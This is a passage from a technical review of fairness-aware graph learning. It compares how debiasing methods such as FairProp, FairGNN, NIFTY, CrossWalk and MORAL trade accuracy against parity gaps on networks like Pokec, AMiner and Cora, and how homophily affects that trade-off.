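The two studies used different versions of Cora, with 5,278 citations in Kariotakis and Konar's version and 7,981 in the other. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because PubMed has the same number of papers and citations in both studies, yet its untreated gap is 0.439 in one and 0.081 in the other.

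The choice of attribute and measure probably matters more. Spinelli and colleagues define the gap by how often a model predicts a link, while Kariotakis and Konar compare average probabilities. With the odd and even groups and a balanced test set, a perfect yes-or-no predictor would have a gap of about 0.45 on Cora. If a pair's probability depended only on whether it had an edge, a gap of 0.031 would mean that the average probability was only about 0.07 higher for edges than for non-edges.

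Such a narrow range can still give an AUC of 0.908, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A test set with many more non-edges than edges would also produce a small gap. Kariotakis and Konar say they sampled non-edges but do not give the ratio.

### Equal averages and unequal rates

Kariotakis and Konar compare average probabilities because link predictors usually rank pairs and have no natural cut-off between "link" and "no link". But equal averages do not guarantee equal rates once someone chooses a cut-off. Suppose a model scores 20 pairs as follows.

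| Pairs | With an edge | Without an edge | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 same-region pairs | 5 at 0.70 | 5 at 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 mixed pairs | 2 at 0.58 | 8 at 0.48 | 0.50 |

The gap in average scores is 0. AUC is 1 because every edge scores higher than every non-edge. The gap in predicted links depends on the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Same-region pairs predicted | Mixed pairs predicted | Gap |
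|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |

At 0.5, every prediction is correct, and the gap equals the true difference in link rates. The lower bound implies that closing it would require at least three errors in 20 pairs. At 0.4, the gap favours mixed pairs instead.

A platform that suggested only the five highest-scoring pairs would suggest only same-region links. Mattos and colleagues criticise parity gaps for missing this kind of imbalance, and propose a measure based on the ranking itself:

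$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi_k\,\Vert\,\pi).$$

Here $\hat\pi_k$ is the mix of pair types among the first $k$ suggestions, and $\pi$ is the mix among the edges of the original network. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the first mix is from the second, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights $1/\log_2(k+1)$. NDKL needs no cut-off and gives the most weight to the top of the list. However, a score of 0 means the suggestions match the network's existing mix, so strongly homophilous suggestions can get a perfect score if the network is strongly homophilous too. Kariotakis and Konar do not report NDKL or any other rank-aware measure of fairness.

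### What the embeddings still reveal

Kariotakis and Konar did not test whether a classifier could recover the sensitive attribute from FairProp's embeddings. The results on linear erasure imply that equal averages can protect against logistic regression but not against stronger classifiers.

On Cora, a neural network might identify the cluster of papers on one topic and learn whether that topic's number is odd or even. The measured losses therefore show how much AUC falls when FairProp brings average scores together, not how much it would fall if the attribute were hidden.

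### Predicting labels and quantities

Kariotakis and Konar also tested FairProp on node classification. This table shows accuracy in per cent and the demographic parity gap in percentage points.

| Network and attribute | Accuracy, before → after | Parity gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, gender | 67.6 → 67.2 | 5.2 → 0.7 |
| Pokec-n, gender | 67.7 → 67.3 | 6.6 → 0.2 |
| Credit, age | 80.9 → 80.8 | 3.5 → 0.4 |
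| Recidivism, race | 67.1 → 66.8 | 18.4 → 3.5 |

Edges in Credit connect bank clients with similar payment behaviour, and edges in Recidivism connect defendants with similar criminal profiles, so neither is a social network in the usual sense.

These gaps are calculated from final yes-or-no labels, so they avoid the problem with average scores. On both Pokec networks, the loss of 0.4 points is smaller than the variation between runs. The lower bound on error allows such a small loss because the untreated model already mislabels about a third of the users. Gender also has little influence on who befriends whom on Pokec, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy would be lost by removing the influence of region.

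Equal averages work better in this task because the vectors FairProp propagates are the class scores themselves. Shifting one group's scores resembles giving that group its own cut-off. If the scores are distributed similarly around the average in both groups, the rates of positive labels will also be similar. The remaining gap of 3.5 points on Recidivism may mean the distributions differ there. The proof for node classification doesn't rule out such a gap, because it covers average probabilities, not final labels.

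The shift also requires the sensitive attribute of every node, including the nodes whose labels the model must predict. FairProp therefore uses the attribute directly, which may count as disparate treatment even if it makes the outcomes more equal.

The choice of GNN affected accuracy more than the debiasing did. FairGAT, which reduces the weight of neighbours that contribute to group differences, reached 69.4% accuracy on Pokec-z and 68.6% on Pokec-n, higher than untreated APPNP. Its parity gaps were 2.0 and 2.3 points, larger than FairProp's but less than half of APPNP's.

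When the task is to predict a quantity, the model has no sigmoid or cut-off at the end, so equal average embeddings produce exactly equal average predictions. Kariotakis and Konar predicted how much of their profile Pokec users had completed, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The gap between the average predictions fell from 0.091 to 0 on Pokec-z and from 0.152 to 0 on Pokec-n, while the mean absolute error stayed at about 0.20.

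On German Credit, a network of 1,000 loan applicants, removing a gap of 0.089 between the average predicted credit scores of men and women raised the prediction error by 19%, from 0.404 to 0.481. Allowing the averages to differ slightly reduced the error to 0.448. In the other experiments, allowing a slight difference widened the gap between groups and barely improved accuracy.

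## Node classification on Pokec and AMiner

When gender was the sensitive attribute, FairProp lowered node classification accuracy on Pokec by only 0.4 percentage points. Region is a harder test because friendships on Pokec follow it much more closely. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used region and compared ten fairness methods on seven datasets, including two samples of Pokec and two co-authorship networks. Its results therefore show whether networks of the same type lose similar amounts of accuracy.

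### Labels, attributes and tuning

The task on Pokec-z and Pokec-n is to predict a user's field of work. AMiner-S and AMiner-L are co-authorship networks from AMiner, a database of research papers. The task on these two networks is to predict a researcher's main field. The node features come from paper abstracts, and the sensitive attribute is the continent of the researcher's institution. AMiner-S has 39,424 researchers, with an average of 2.7 co-authors each. AMiner-L, which Dong and colleagues sampled by random walk, has 129,726 researchers, with an average of 9.1 co-authors each.

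All the tasks have two classes. Dong and colleagues do not explain how they reduced the research fields to two classes, or the continents to the two groups that their parity gap requires. *FairGP* (2024), which also uses AMiner-L, keeps the first class and merges all the others. If the benchmark does the same, the task is to tell one field from the rest, and one class may be much larger than the other. A model can then be highly accurate while barely distinguishing the classes, so AUC is more informative.

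The other three datasets, German Credit, Credit Defaulter and Recidivism, link people with similar records, not friends or co-authors.

For each method, Dong and colleagues tried a grid of settings and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation nodes. They report averages over three runs. The baselines without debiasing are DeepWalk for the random-walk methods and GCN for the GNN methods.

### CrossWalk, FairGNN, NIFTY and FairVGNN

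Fairwalk changes a random walk only at nodes with neighbours in more than one group. CrossWalk, which Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CrossWalk*, also steers walks towards the edge of a group. It first takes short walks from each node $u$ and records $m(u)$, the share of visited nodes that belong to other groups. If node $v$ has neighbours both inside and outside its group, and edges have no weights, the probability of a step from $v$ to $u$ is

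$$P(v\to u)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{m(u)^p}{\sum_{z\in N_v}m(z)^p} & \text{if } u \text{ is in the same group as } v,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\alpha}{|R_v|}\,\dfrac{m(u)^p}{\sum_{z\in N_v^c}m(z)^p} & \text{if } u \text{ is in another group } c.\end{cases}$$

$N_v$ contains the neighbours of $v$ in its own group, $N_v^c$ contains those in group $c$, and $|R_v|$ is the number of other groups among its neighbours. The walk leaves the group with probability $\alpha$, and a larger $p$ biases it more strongly towards the group's boundary.

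In the ten-person network, Fairwalk moves from Cleo to Gia, her only southern friend, half of the time and to each of her three northern friends 17% of the time. CrossWalk with $\alpha=0.5$, $p=1$ and two-step walks also moves to Gia half of the time, but it moves to Ana 26% of the time, because she has a southern friend, and to Ben and Dan 12% of the time each.

Khajehnejad and colleagues tested node classification on a friendship network of 441 students. They report that CrossWalk narrowed the difference in accuracy between two age groups with little loss of overall accuracy.

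The other three methods modify a GNN. FairGNN uses adversarial training, much like the method of Liao and colleagues, and also estimates the sensitive attribute for nodes where it is missing.

NIFTY makes copies of the network in which it flips the sensitive attribute, perturbs other features or drops edges. It then penalizes the GNN for treating a node differently in the original and the copy. FairVGNN masks node features that correlate with the sensitive attribute, so that less information about the attribute enters the GNN.

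### Results on the four networks

The table shows AUC multiplied by 100, with the demographic parity gap in percentage points in brackets.

| Method | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | AMiner-S | AMiner-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, untreated | 66.5 (5.5) | 61.9 (5.9) | 73.6 (6.8) | 82.7 (6.4) |
| Fairwalk | 64.9 (0.6) | 61.5 (0.3) | 65.4 (3.1) | 88.7 (4.3) |
| CrossWalk | 59.0 (1.8) | 63.0 (0.2) | 64.4 (3.6) | 89.7 (5.6) |
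| GCN, untreated | 64.2 (10.4) | 67.1 (14.7) | 82.0 (7.3) | 86.8 (6.8) |
| FairGNN | 69.5 (2.1) | 68.5 (8.1) | 86.2 (5.4) | out of memory |
| NIFTY | 62.6 (2.5) | 66.8 (2.4) | 79.3 (3.3) | 86.6 (5.9) |
| FairVGNN | 71.2 (6.3) | 70.1 (5.3) | out of memory | out of memory |

Fairwalk's AUC is 1.6 points lower than DeepWalk's on Pokec-z, 0.3 lower on Pokec-n and 8.2 lower on AMiner-S, but 6.0 higher on AMiner-L. CrossWalk's AUC is also lower than DeepWalk's on AMiner-S and higher on AMiner-L, and it is higher on one Pokec sample and lower on the other. Knowing the type of network is therefore not enough to predict whether accuracy will rise or fall.

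The large drop on AMiner-S is hard to attribute to debiasing. Fairwalk had no significant effect on DBLP, probably because many authors there have co-authors on only one continent, and researchers in AMiner-S have even fewer co-authors. Differences between programs may explain more of the drop. Dong and colleagues ran each debiasing method with its authors' code, so Fairwalk and DeepWalk may also differ in details such as walk length.

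The gain on AMiner-L is also uncertain because DeepWalk's AUC there has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. With three runs per method, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for Fairwalk's gain. CrossWalk's similar gain doesn't independently confirm it, because both comparisons use the same DeepWalk runs. However, accuracy also rose, from 88.5% to 96.2% with Fairwalk, and varied less between runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

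The smallest parity gaps in the table are probably too low. Fairwalk's gap on Pokec-n is 0.29 with a standard deviation of 2.12. A gap cannot be negative, so three runs with an average gap of 0.29 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.50. Dong and colleagues may have averaged signed differences, so that runs favouring opposite regions cancelled out. In that case, the typical gap in a single run would be about 1.7 points, still well below DeepWalk's 5.9.

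Among the GNN methods, FairGNN and FairVGNN have a higher AUC than the untreated GCN on every network where they ran, while NIFTY's AUC is slightly lower on all four. All three reduced the parity gap in every case. The accuracy results are sometimes less favourable. On Pokec-n, FairGNN's AUC is 1.5 points higher than GCN's, but its accuracy is 1.3 points lower.

EDITS and FairEdit ran out of memory on all four networks. The remaining three methods, InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE, aim for individual fairness, meaning that similar people should get similar predictions. They lowered AUC by 2.9 to 14.4 points in all nine tests they completed on these networks. Their main aim is not to hide region or continent, so these losses do not measure the accuracy cost of debiasing as defined here.

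### How a debiased model can beat its baseline

Dong and colleagues conclude from such gains that fairer predictions need not be less accurate. The table supports that conclusion. The benchmark can rule out chance as the cause of the largest gains, but it cannot separate the effect of debiasing from several other possible causes.

Random variation is larger than the reported standard deviations indicate. Dong and colleagues report the untreated GCN in two comparisons, with an AUC on Pokec-z of 64.2 in one and 66.5 in the other. On AMiner-L it is 86.8 and 88.2, although the standard deviation is only 0.1 both times. With the higher baseline, FairGNN's gain on Pokec-z shrinks from 5.3 to 3.0 points, and NIFTY's loss grows from 1.6 to 3.9. Chance could therefore explain differences of one or two points, but it probably doesn't explain FairVGNN's gain on Pokec-z, which is 4.7 points even with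 the higher baseline.

The benchmark also tuned every method by grid search with the same selection rule, which avoids the most obvious kind of uneven tuning. *FairGSE* (2025), by contrast, ran a search for its new method on Pokec but used the competing methods at their authors' recommended settings.

But a grid search can favour debiased models, because they usually have more hyperparameters to vary. If the AUCs of different settings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 27 settings will be about one point better, on average, than the best of nine. Dong and colleagues do not report how many settings they tried for each method, or whether the validation loss included the methods' fairness penalties. If it did not, the selection rule favoured settings with weak debiasing.

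A third possibility is that the gain comes from something the method adds besides debiasing. NIFTY's altered networks, for example, resemble the plain edge dropout that improved GCN's accuracy on Cora. FairVGNN's masks might similarly help by removing noisy features. Researchers could test this by running each method with its debiasing switched off, as Buyl and De Bie did by setting the adversary's weight to zero, but the benchmark includes no such runs.

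These additions help most when the baseline is weak, and the untreated GCN seems to be weak on Pokec-z. DeepWalk has a higher AUC there (66.5 against 64.2), even though it uses only friendships and GCN also uses the users' profiles. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, found a similar weakness across several fairness datasets. XGBoost, which ignores the edges, averaged 70.0% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for GCN. These averages combine social networks with networks built by linking similar records, so the difference on Pokec alone may be smaller.

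Finally, debiasing might remove a misleading signal. When the training and test nodes come from the same network, region is equally informative in both, so it can mislead a model only if the model relies on it too much. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) reports figures for checking this on smaller versions of the Pokec samples, with 7,659 and 6,185 users. The untreated GCN more than doubled the regional difference in both samples. In Pokec-z, 48.5% of users in one region and 51.7% in the other have a positive label, a difference of 3.2 points, while the GCN's positive prediction rates for the two regions differed by 7.1 points. In Pokec-n, the true difference is 3.3 points and the GCN's was 7.9.

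Correcting this exaggeration does not require a loss of accuracy. By the earlier lower bound, exact parity would require an error of only about 1% on these samples, and GCN already misclassifies about a third of users. FairGNN reduced the gaps to 3.0 and 4.5 points without a noticeable gain in accuracy, which fell by 0.5 points on Pokec-z and rose by 0.1 on Pokec-n. A misleading regional signal is therefore unlikely to explain accuracy gains as large as those in the benchmark of Dong and colleagues.

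### Backbone and early stopping

Sasaki's main experiment varied two choices that most comparisons keep fixed. One is the backbone, the GNN design on which a debiasing method builds. The other is the early stopping rule, which determines which version of a model to keep from the many that training produces. Sasaki combined eight methods, including no debiasing, with four backbones and three stopping rules. The rules kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, the highest F1 score, or the highest value of

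$$\text{accuracy}+F_1-\tfrac12\,(\Delta_{\text{DP}}+\Delta_{\text{EO}}).$$

The stopping rule alone can create an apparent trade-off between accuracy and fairness, even without a debiasing method. Suppose an untreated model has an accuracy of 68.6% after 40 epochs, with a parity gap of 7 points and an equal opportunity gap of 9. After 60 epochs, its accuracy is 68.2%, its gaps are 3 and 4 points, and its F1 score is unchanged. The first rule selects the 40-epoch version and the third selects the 60-epoch version, so switching from the first to the third cuts both gaps by more than half and lowers accuracy by 0.4 points.

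Sasaki estimated how much of the variation in results came from each choice using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The experiments covered four versions of Pokec and three knowledge graphs (YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata), in which edges represent relationships between people, such as parent and child. On the knowledge graphs, the task was to predict occupation, and the sensitive attribute was nationality or gender.

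| Networks and measure | Method | Backbone | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec, accuracy | 78.0% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| Pokec, parity gap | 84.4% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| Pokec, equal opportunity gap | 69.1% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
| Knowledge graphs, accuracy | 46.6% | 9.3% | 44.2% |
| Knowledge graphs, parity gap | 48.5% | 4.0% | 47.4% |
| Knowledge graphs, equal opportunity gap | 48.3% | 2.3% | 49.5% |

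On Pokec, the debiasing method matters most, but the stopping rule accounts for 15% to 30% of the variation in fairness. On the knowledge graphs, the stopping rule matters about as much as the method. The backbone affects accuracy more than fairness.

The untreated model was one of the most sensitive to these choices. On Pokec, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 8% across backbones and about 11% across stopping rules. For NIFTY, both figures were below 3%. An unfavourable setup for the untreated model can therefore make debiasing appear not to reduce accuracy.

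In Wikidata, an extreme example, about 67% of the labelled people are politicians. The untreated GCN had an accuracy of 67.1%, barely better than labelling everybody a politician, and a parity gap of 2.0 points. FairSIN, a method meant to neutralise bias, raised accuracy to 73.0% but widened the gap to 21.1 points. Men in these data are much more likely than women to be politicians, so a model that learns to recognise politicians will usually have a larger gap than one that gives nearly everybody the same label.

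Across all combinations, accuracy and the equal opportunity gap rose together on the knowledge graphs, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.84. The correlations were 0.45 and 0.62 on the smaller Pokec samples, and −0.22 and −0.04 on the full samples. Whether more accurate models are less fair can therefore differ even between smaller and full samples of the same social network.

### Later tests on Pokec and AMiner

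Several newer studies repeat parts of the comparison. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing*, tested FairGNN and NIFTY on Pokec, using region as the sensitive attribute and ten random data splits. The table compares accuracy costs, in percentage points, across three studies. A negative number means the debiased model was more accurate than the GCN without debiasing.

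| Study | FairGNN, Pokec-z | FairGNN, Pokec-n | NIFTY, Pokec-z | NIFTY, Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | −0.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Sasaki, smaller samples | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Sasaki, full samples | 2.4 | 4.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Liu, Chung and colleagues | 4.8 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

For the same method on the same social network, the loss in accuracy ranges from zero to more than eight points. Part of NIFTY's large loss in the last row may come from its architecture, which had one GCN layer while the untreated model had two. Architecture does not explain FairGNN's losses of 4.8 and 6.1 points, because FairGNN had the same two-layer design as the untreated model.

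The gains in fairness vary just as much. Dong and colleagues found that NIFTY reduced the parity gap on Pokec-n from 14.7 to 2.4 points. In Sasaki's smaller sample, NIFTY widened the gap from 7.9 to 9.4 points. On the full samples, FairGNN was less accurate than the untreated GCN and had slightly larger parity gaps.

Other debiasing methods lost less accuracy on Pokec-z. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) reports an accuracy of 69.9% for GCN and 67.3% to 69.7% for three debiased models, whose parity gaps were about half of GCN's. The standard deviations, about two points, are almost as large as the biggest loss.

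In *FairGE*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested models on the AMiner-S co-authorship network after removing the sensitive attribute for some researchers. With 10% of values missing, FairGNN was 2.9 points less accurate than GCN (86.0% vs. 88.9%). With 20% missing, it was 3.9 points more accurate (87.6% vs. 83.7%). Most of this reversal comes from a 5.1-point drop in GCN's accuracy. GCN does not use the attribute for debiasing, so the extra missing values should hardly affect it. The reversal is therefore more plausibly due to the baseline's instability than to debiasing.

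### Missing tests on citation networks

Dong, Sasaki, Luo, Liu and their colleagues did not use any citation networks, so their benchmarks can show how much debiasing reduces node classification accuracy only in social and co-authorship networks. One obstacle to using citation networks is that topic usually serves as both the stand-in for a sensitive attribute and the label to predict. A model cannot predict a paper's topic accurately while making predictions that are independent of topic. A useful test would need a separate sensitive attribute, such as the country where a paper's authors work. Sasaki notes that most public network datasets lack either a sensitive attribute or a label for prediction.

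## Experiments that vary homophily

Cora, DBLP and Pokec differ in homophily, but also in size, density, node features and number of groups, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of homophily. Researchers can instead generate networks with a chosen homophily, rewire real ones, or compare different nodes within one network. Most of these experiments measure how unfair the predictions are, but few measure how much debiasing reduces accuracy, which may respond differently to homophily.

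### Synthetic networks with two kinds of homophily

Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, generated networks of 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges in which they set label homophily and attribute homophily separately. Each took the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives 25 combinations. A new node $u$ links to an existing node $v$ with a probability proportional to

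$$H_S(u,v)\cdot H_C(u,v)\cdot d_v.$$

$H_S$ equals the chosen attribute homophily if the two nodes belong to the same group, and 1 minus that value if they don't. $H_C$ is defined the same way for labels, and $d_v$ is the number of links that $v$ already has. At an attribute homophily of 0.9, a node is nine times as likely to link to a member of its own group as to a member of the other group, if the two candidates have the same label and number of links.

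The experiments compared two families of GNN. Homophilous designs, such as GCN and GAT, average a node's vector with those of its neighbours. Heterophilous designs, such as GraphSAGE and H2GCN, process the node's own vector separately, so its information is not lost when its neighbours are of a different kind.

When label and attribute were independent, the heterophilous designs had higher F1 scores and smaller gaps between groups in nearly every kind of neighbourhood. Their advantage was largest where at least 80% or at most 20% of a node's neighbours belonged to its own group. In a second set of networks, belonging to a group made one label three times as likely. The homophilous designs were most unfair in neighbourhoods where label homophily and attribute homophily diverged. Their parity and equal opportunity gaps were 18% and 35% larger, respectively, than those of the other designs.

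In the first set of networks, both groups have the same share of positive labels, so the lower bound on error is zero. Any gap there comes from the model, and removing it need not reduce accuracy. However, the paper describes the node features only as noisy signals of the sensitive attribute and does not explain what information they carry about the label.

Even weakening that signal to a quarter of its full strength barely changed the homophilous designs' gaps when attribute homophily was high, because averaging over neighbours shrinks the scatter within each group. Suppose the two groups' features centre on 0.25 and −0.25 with a standard deviation of 1, so the centres are half a standard deviation apart. If each node has 20 neighbours, 90% of them from its own group, the averages centre on 0.20 and −0.20, but their standard deviation is only about 0.22. The centres are now nearly two standard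 deviations apart.

On Pokec-n, with region as the sensitive attribute, the heterophilous designs were 69% accurate with a parity gap of 1 point, compared with 66% and 6 points for the homophilous designs. On a network of 403 basketball players, the heterophilous designs again had higher accuracy (72% against 63%) and a smaller parity gap (4 points against 8), but their equal opportunity gap was larger (11 points against 6).

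Loveland and colleagues measured how homophily affects unfairness, but they did not apply any debiasing method, so their experiments do not measure homophily's effect on the accuracy cost. Their results add to the evidence that a GCN without debiasing is a weak baseline.

### Nodes in unusual neighbourhoods

Local homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that have the same label as the node, varies widely within a network, and the network's overall homophily does not show this variation. Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, studied nodes whose local homophily is rare in their network. A GNN is trained on few such nodes, and its predictions for them may be unfair.

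They first analysed a simple GNN trained on data in which label and sensitive attribute always coincide. They then compared its scores for two test nodes with the same label but different attributes. The expected difference is

$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{\mu_s^2}{\mu_l^2+\mu_s^2}\cdot\frac{1+d(2h+2\alpha-1)}{1+d(2h-1)}.$$

Here $k/n$ is the share of training nodes in the first group, and $\mu_l$ and $\mu_s$ measure how strongly the features encode the label and the attribute. The network has homophily $h$, every node has $d$ neighbours, and the test nodes' local homophily is $h+\alpha$.

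The formula does not fully support Loveland and Koutra's conclusion that the difference grows as $\alpha$ moves away from zero. With ten neighbours and a homophily of 0.8, the last factor is 1 for typical nodes, 0 for nodes with a local homophily of 0.45, and −1 for nodes at 0.1. Nodes with moderately low local homophily should therefore get more equal treatment than typical ones. The difference returns to its original size only at very low local homophily, where it favours the other group.

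The experiments used three datasets built for the study. Tolokers links workers on a crowdsourcing platform, and the task is to predict bans, with language as the sensitive attribute. The other two are friendship networks, one from Facebook (predicting students' majors) and one from Pokec (predicting jobs), both with gender as the sensitive attribute. Each model was evaluated on two kinds of test set, one with the same mix of local homophily levels as the training data and one with mostly rare levels.

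The parity gap was larger on unusual nodes than on typical ones by 8.6 points in Tolokers and 13.6 in Pokec, but smaller by 3.4 in Facebook. These figures are averages across ordinary and debiased models. Loveland and Koutra also rewired the networks to change their label homophily. Compared with typical nodes, unusual nodes had a gap 8.8 points larger in the homophilous versions and 5.4 points smaller in the heterophilous versions.

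They don't calculate an accuracy cost, but we can calculate one from their scores. The next table gives the cost in points, as the untreated model's F1 score minus that of the debiased model with the same GNN design. A negative number means the debiased model was more accurate.

| Dataset and method | GCN, typical nodes | GCN, unusual nodes | GraphSAGE, typical nodes | GraphSAGE, unusual nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
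| Tolokers, FairGNN | −9 | 0 | −6 | −8 |
| Tolokers, NIFTY | 69 | 56 | 72 | 45 |
| Pokec, FairGNN | 3 | −6 | 5 | −4 |
| Pokec, NIFTY | 4 | −4 | 6 | −3 |
| Facebook, FairGNN | 1 | −2 | 7 | 12 |
| Facebook, NIFTY | 2 | −1 | 4 | 8 |

On Pokec, debiasing lowered scores by a few points on typical nodes but did not lower them on unusual ones. On Facebook, the loss was larger on unusual nodes with GraphSAGE but not with GCN. NIFTY's large losses on Tolokers suggest that the run failed. The reported F1 equals accuracy in this task, and NIFTY scored at least 56 points below a model without edges. Its accuracy was therefore at most 44%, and reversing all its predictions would have made it more accurate.

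The rewired networks give a clearer comparison. In the homophilous versions, the F1 scores of GCN and GraphSAGE were on average 18 points lower on unusual nodes than on typical ones, compared with 7 points lower for the FairGNN versions. FairGNN therefore lowered F1 by about 11 points less on unusual nodes than on typical ones, or raised it by that much more. Debiasing may have made the model rely less on a node's neighbours, which would help where those neighbours are misleading. In the heterophilous versions, FairGNN's effect on F1 differed between unusual and typical nodes by about 7 points in the same direction.

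In these results, unusual nodes in homophilous networks tend to get less fair predictions, but debiasing loses less accuracy on them. Loveland and Koutra report only changes for the rewired networks, so the size of the accuracy loss itself is unknown. They also don't control attribute homophily, which rewiring by label may have changed.

### Four datasets with different homophily

*Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (Merchant and Castillo, 2023) compares debiasing methods with untreated GNNs on four datasets.

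| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Attribute homophily | Label | Label homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.81 | credit risk | 0.60 |
| Credit | age | 0.96 | default | 0.74 |
| Penn94 (Facebook) | gender | 0.52 | graduation year | 0.78 |
| Pokec-z | region | 0.95 | profession | 0.74 |

They introduced two methods, PFR-AX and PostProcess. PFR-AX changes the node features and the network so that people with the same rank in different groups, such as applicants for similar loans, become more alike. PostProcess leaves the model unchanged and switches a random share of the protected group's negative predictions to positive. Each switched prediction is a new error if the person's true label is negative.

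No method was best on all four datasets. On German Credit, PFR-AX reduced the parity gap by up to 70% while lowering AUC by less than 5%, and a light version of PostProcess reduced the gap by up to 80% while lowering AUC by less than 1%. NIFTY reduced the gap from 5.16 to 2.18 points but lowered AUC by 4.2%. These percentages are relative, so each fall in AUC is a larger share of the model's advantage over chance.

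PFR-AX and PostProcess also did well on Credit. On Penn94 and Pokec-z, changing only the features or only the network worked better, and PostProcess lost accuracy without making predictions fairer. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the features worked best on Pokec-z.

The pair of homophily values therefore does not determine which method works. Credit and Pokec-z have almost the same pair, but different methods worked better on each. The same method failed on both Pokec-z and Penn94, even though their attribute homophily is very different. Credit's attribute homophily of 0.96 is less extreme than it looks because one age group is much larger than the other. Oldenburg and colleagues calculate a chance level of 0.84 for it. Even with this correction, Credit and Pokec-z are both strongly homophilous.

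The bias of the untreated model may matter more than homophily. Merchant and Castillo note that the GNNs were already less biased on Pokec-z, so there was little unfairness for flipping predictions to correct. Their main plots leave out every method that reduced AUC by more than 5%, so anyone who reads only the plots will underestimate how much debiasing can reduce AUC.

### When debiasing should cost the most

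In node classification, a node's neighbours help predict its label when label homophily is high, and its group when attribute homophily is high. A model loses little accuracy by ignoring neighbours if label homophily is near chance, and the edges contain little group information to remove if attribute homophily is near chance. Debiasing should therefore reduce accuracy most when both are high and the edges within groups are also the most useful for predicting the label.

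The last condition does not follow from the first two. The table shows how FairDrop at $\delta=0.25$ affects label homophily in three networks with an attribute homophily of 0.80. The first two networks are invented.

| Network | Same label, edges within groups | Same label, edges between groups | Label homophily before | Label homophily after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
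| Strong overlap | 90% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| The ten people, job | 58% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The first two networks have identical homophily values, but FairDrop makes neighbours a worse guide to the label only in the second. Among the ten people, all three friendships between regions join people with the same job, so FairDrop makes neighbours a better guide. FairDrop also removes most of the edges in all three networks, which can reduce accuracy by itself.

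Debiasing lowers accuracy more when the label and the attribute are strongly associated, because the association raises the minimum error at exact parity. High homophily alone does not produce this association. In Pokec, region and field of work both shape friendships, but the share of positive labels differs by only about three percentage points between regions in the samples that Sasaki studied.

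By this reasoning, unfairness and the accuracy lost to debiasing can be greatest at different levels of homophily. Loveland and colleagues' homophilous GNNs were most unfair where label homophily and attribute homophily diverged. In one such case, where attribute homophily is high and label homophily is low, giving up information from neighbours should reduce accuracy only slightly.

None of these node classification experiments tests the prediction directly. Loveland and colleagues vary both kinds of homophily but don't debias, Loveland and Koutra control only one kind, and Merchant and Castillo's datasets differ in many ways besides homophily. A direct test would be to train a model with and without debiasing on each network produced by Loveland and colleagues' generator, which controls both kinds of homophily and the association between label and attribute.

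### NDKL and MORAL

For link prediction, attribute homophily should matter most, since there is no separate label. Measuring its effect requires a suitable measure of fairness, and Mattos and colleagues reject the dyadic parity gap because it hides differences between the two kinds of same-group pair and ignores the order of suggestions. They demonstrated the problem with order using lists made up entirely of real links, in the proportions that give the best possible parity gap. Reordering a list could move one kind of pair from the top to the bottom without changing the gap or the precision, which is the share of suggestions that are real links.

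Their alternative is NDKL, the rank-aware measure defined earlier. Among the ten people, 40% of friendships are north–north, 40% south–south and 20% mixed. The table shows two orderings of the same five suggestions and, at each rank, how far the mix of suggestions so far differs from the mix of friendships in the network.

| Rank | First order | Departure | Second order | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
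| 1 | north–north | 0.92 | north–north | 0.92 |
| 2 | south–south | 0.22 | north–north | 0.92 |
| 3 | mixed | 0.05 | south–south | 0.28 |
| 4 | north–north | 0.05 | south–south | 0.22 |
| 5 | south–south | 0 | mixed | 0 |
| **NDKL** | | **0.37** | | **0.59** |

The first order is fairer by this measure because south–south and mixed pairs appear earlier. No order can score 0, since the first suggestion is always of a single type. This effect is smaller in longer lists, so NDKL values are comparable only for lists of the same length.

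MORAL, the debiasing method of Mattos and colleagues, trains a separate link predictor for each type of pair, using only edges of that type, and each predictor ranks its own candidates. MORAL then merges these rankings into one list from the top down. At each rank, it picks the type that brings the mix of pair types so far closest to the target, normally the mix in the original network, and adds the highest-ranked remaining candidate of that type. For the ten people, this produces the first order in the table.

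As long as no type runs out of candidates, the sequence of types depends only on the target mix. The predictors affect only which pair of a given type is chosen, such as which north–north pair comes first. MORAL's NDKL is therefore known before training, and a low score gives no information about the quality of its predictors.

### What the reproduction corrected

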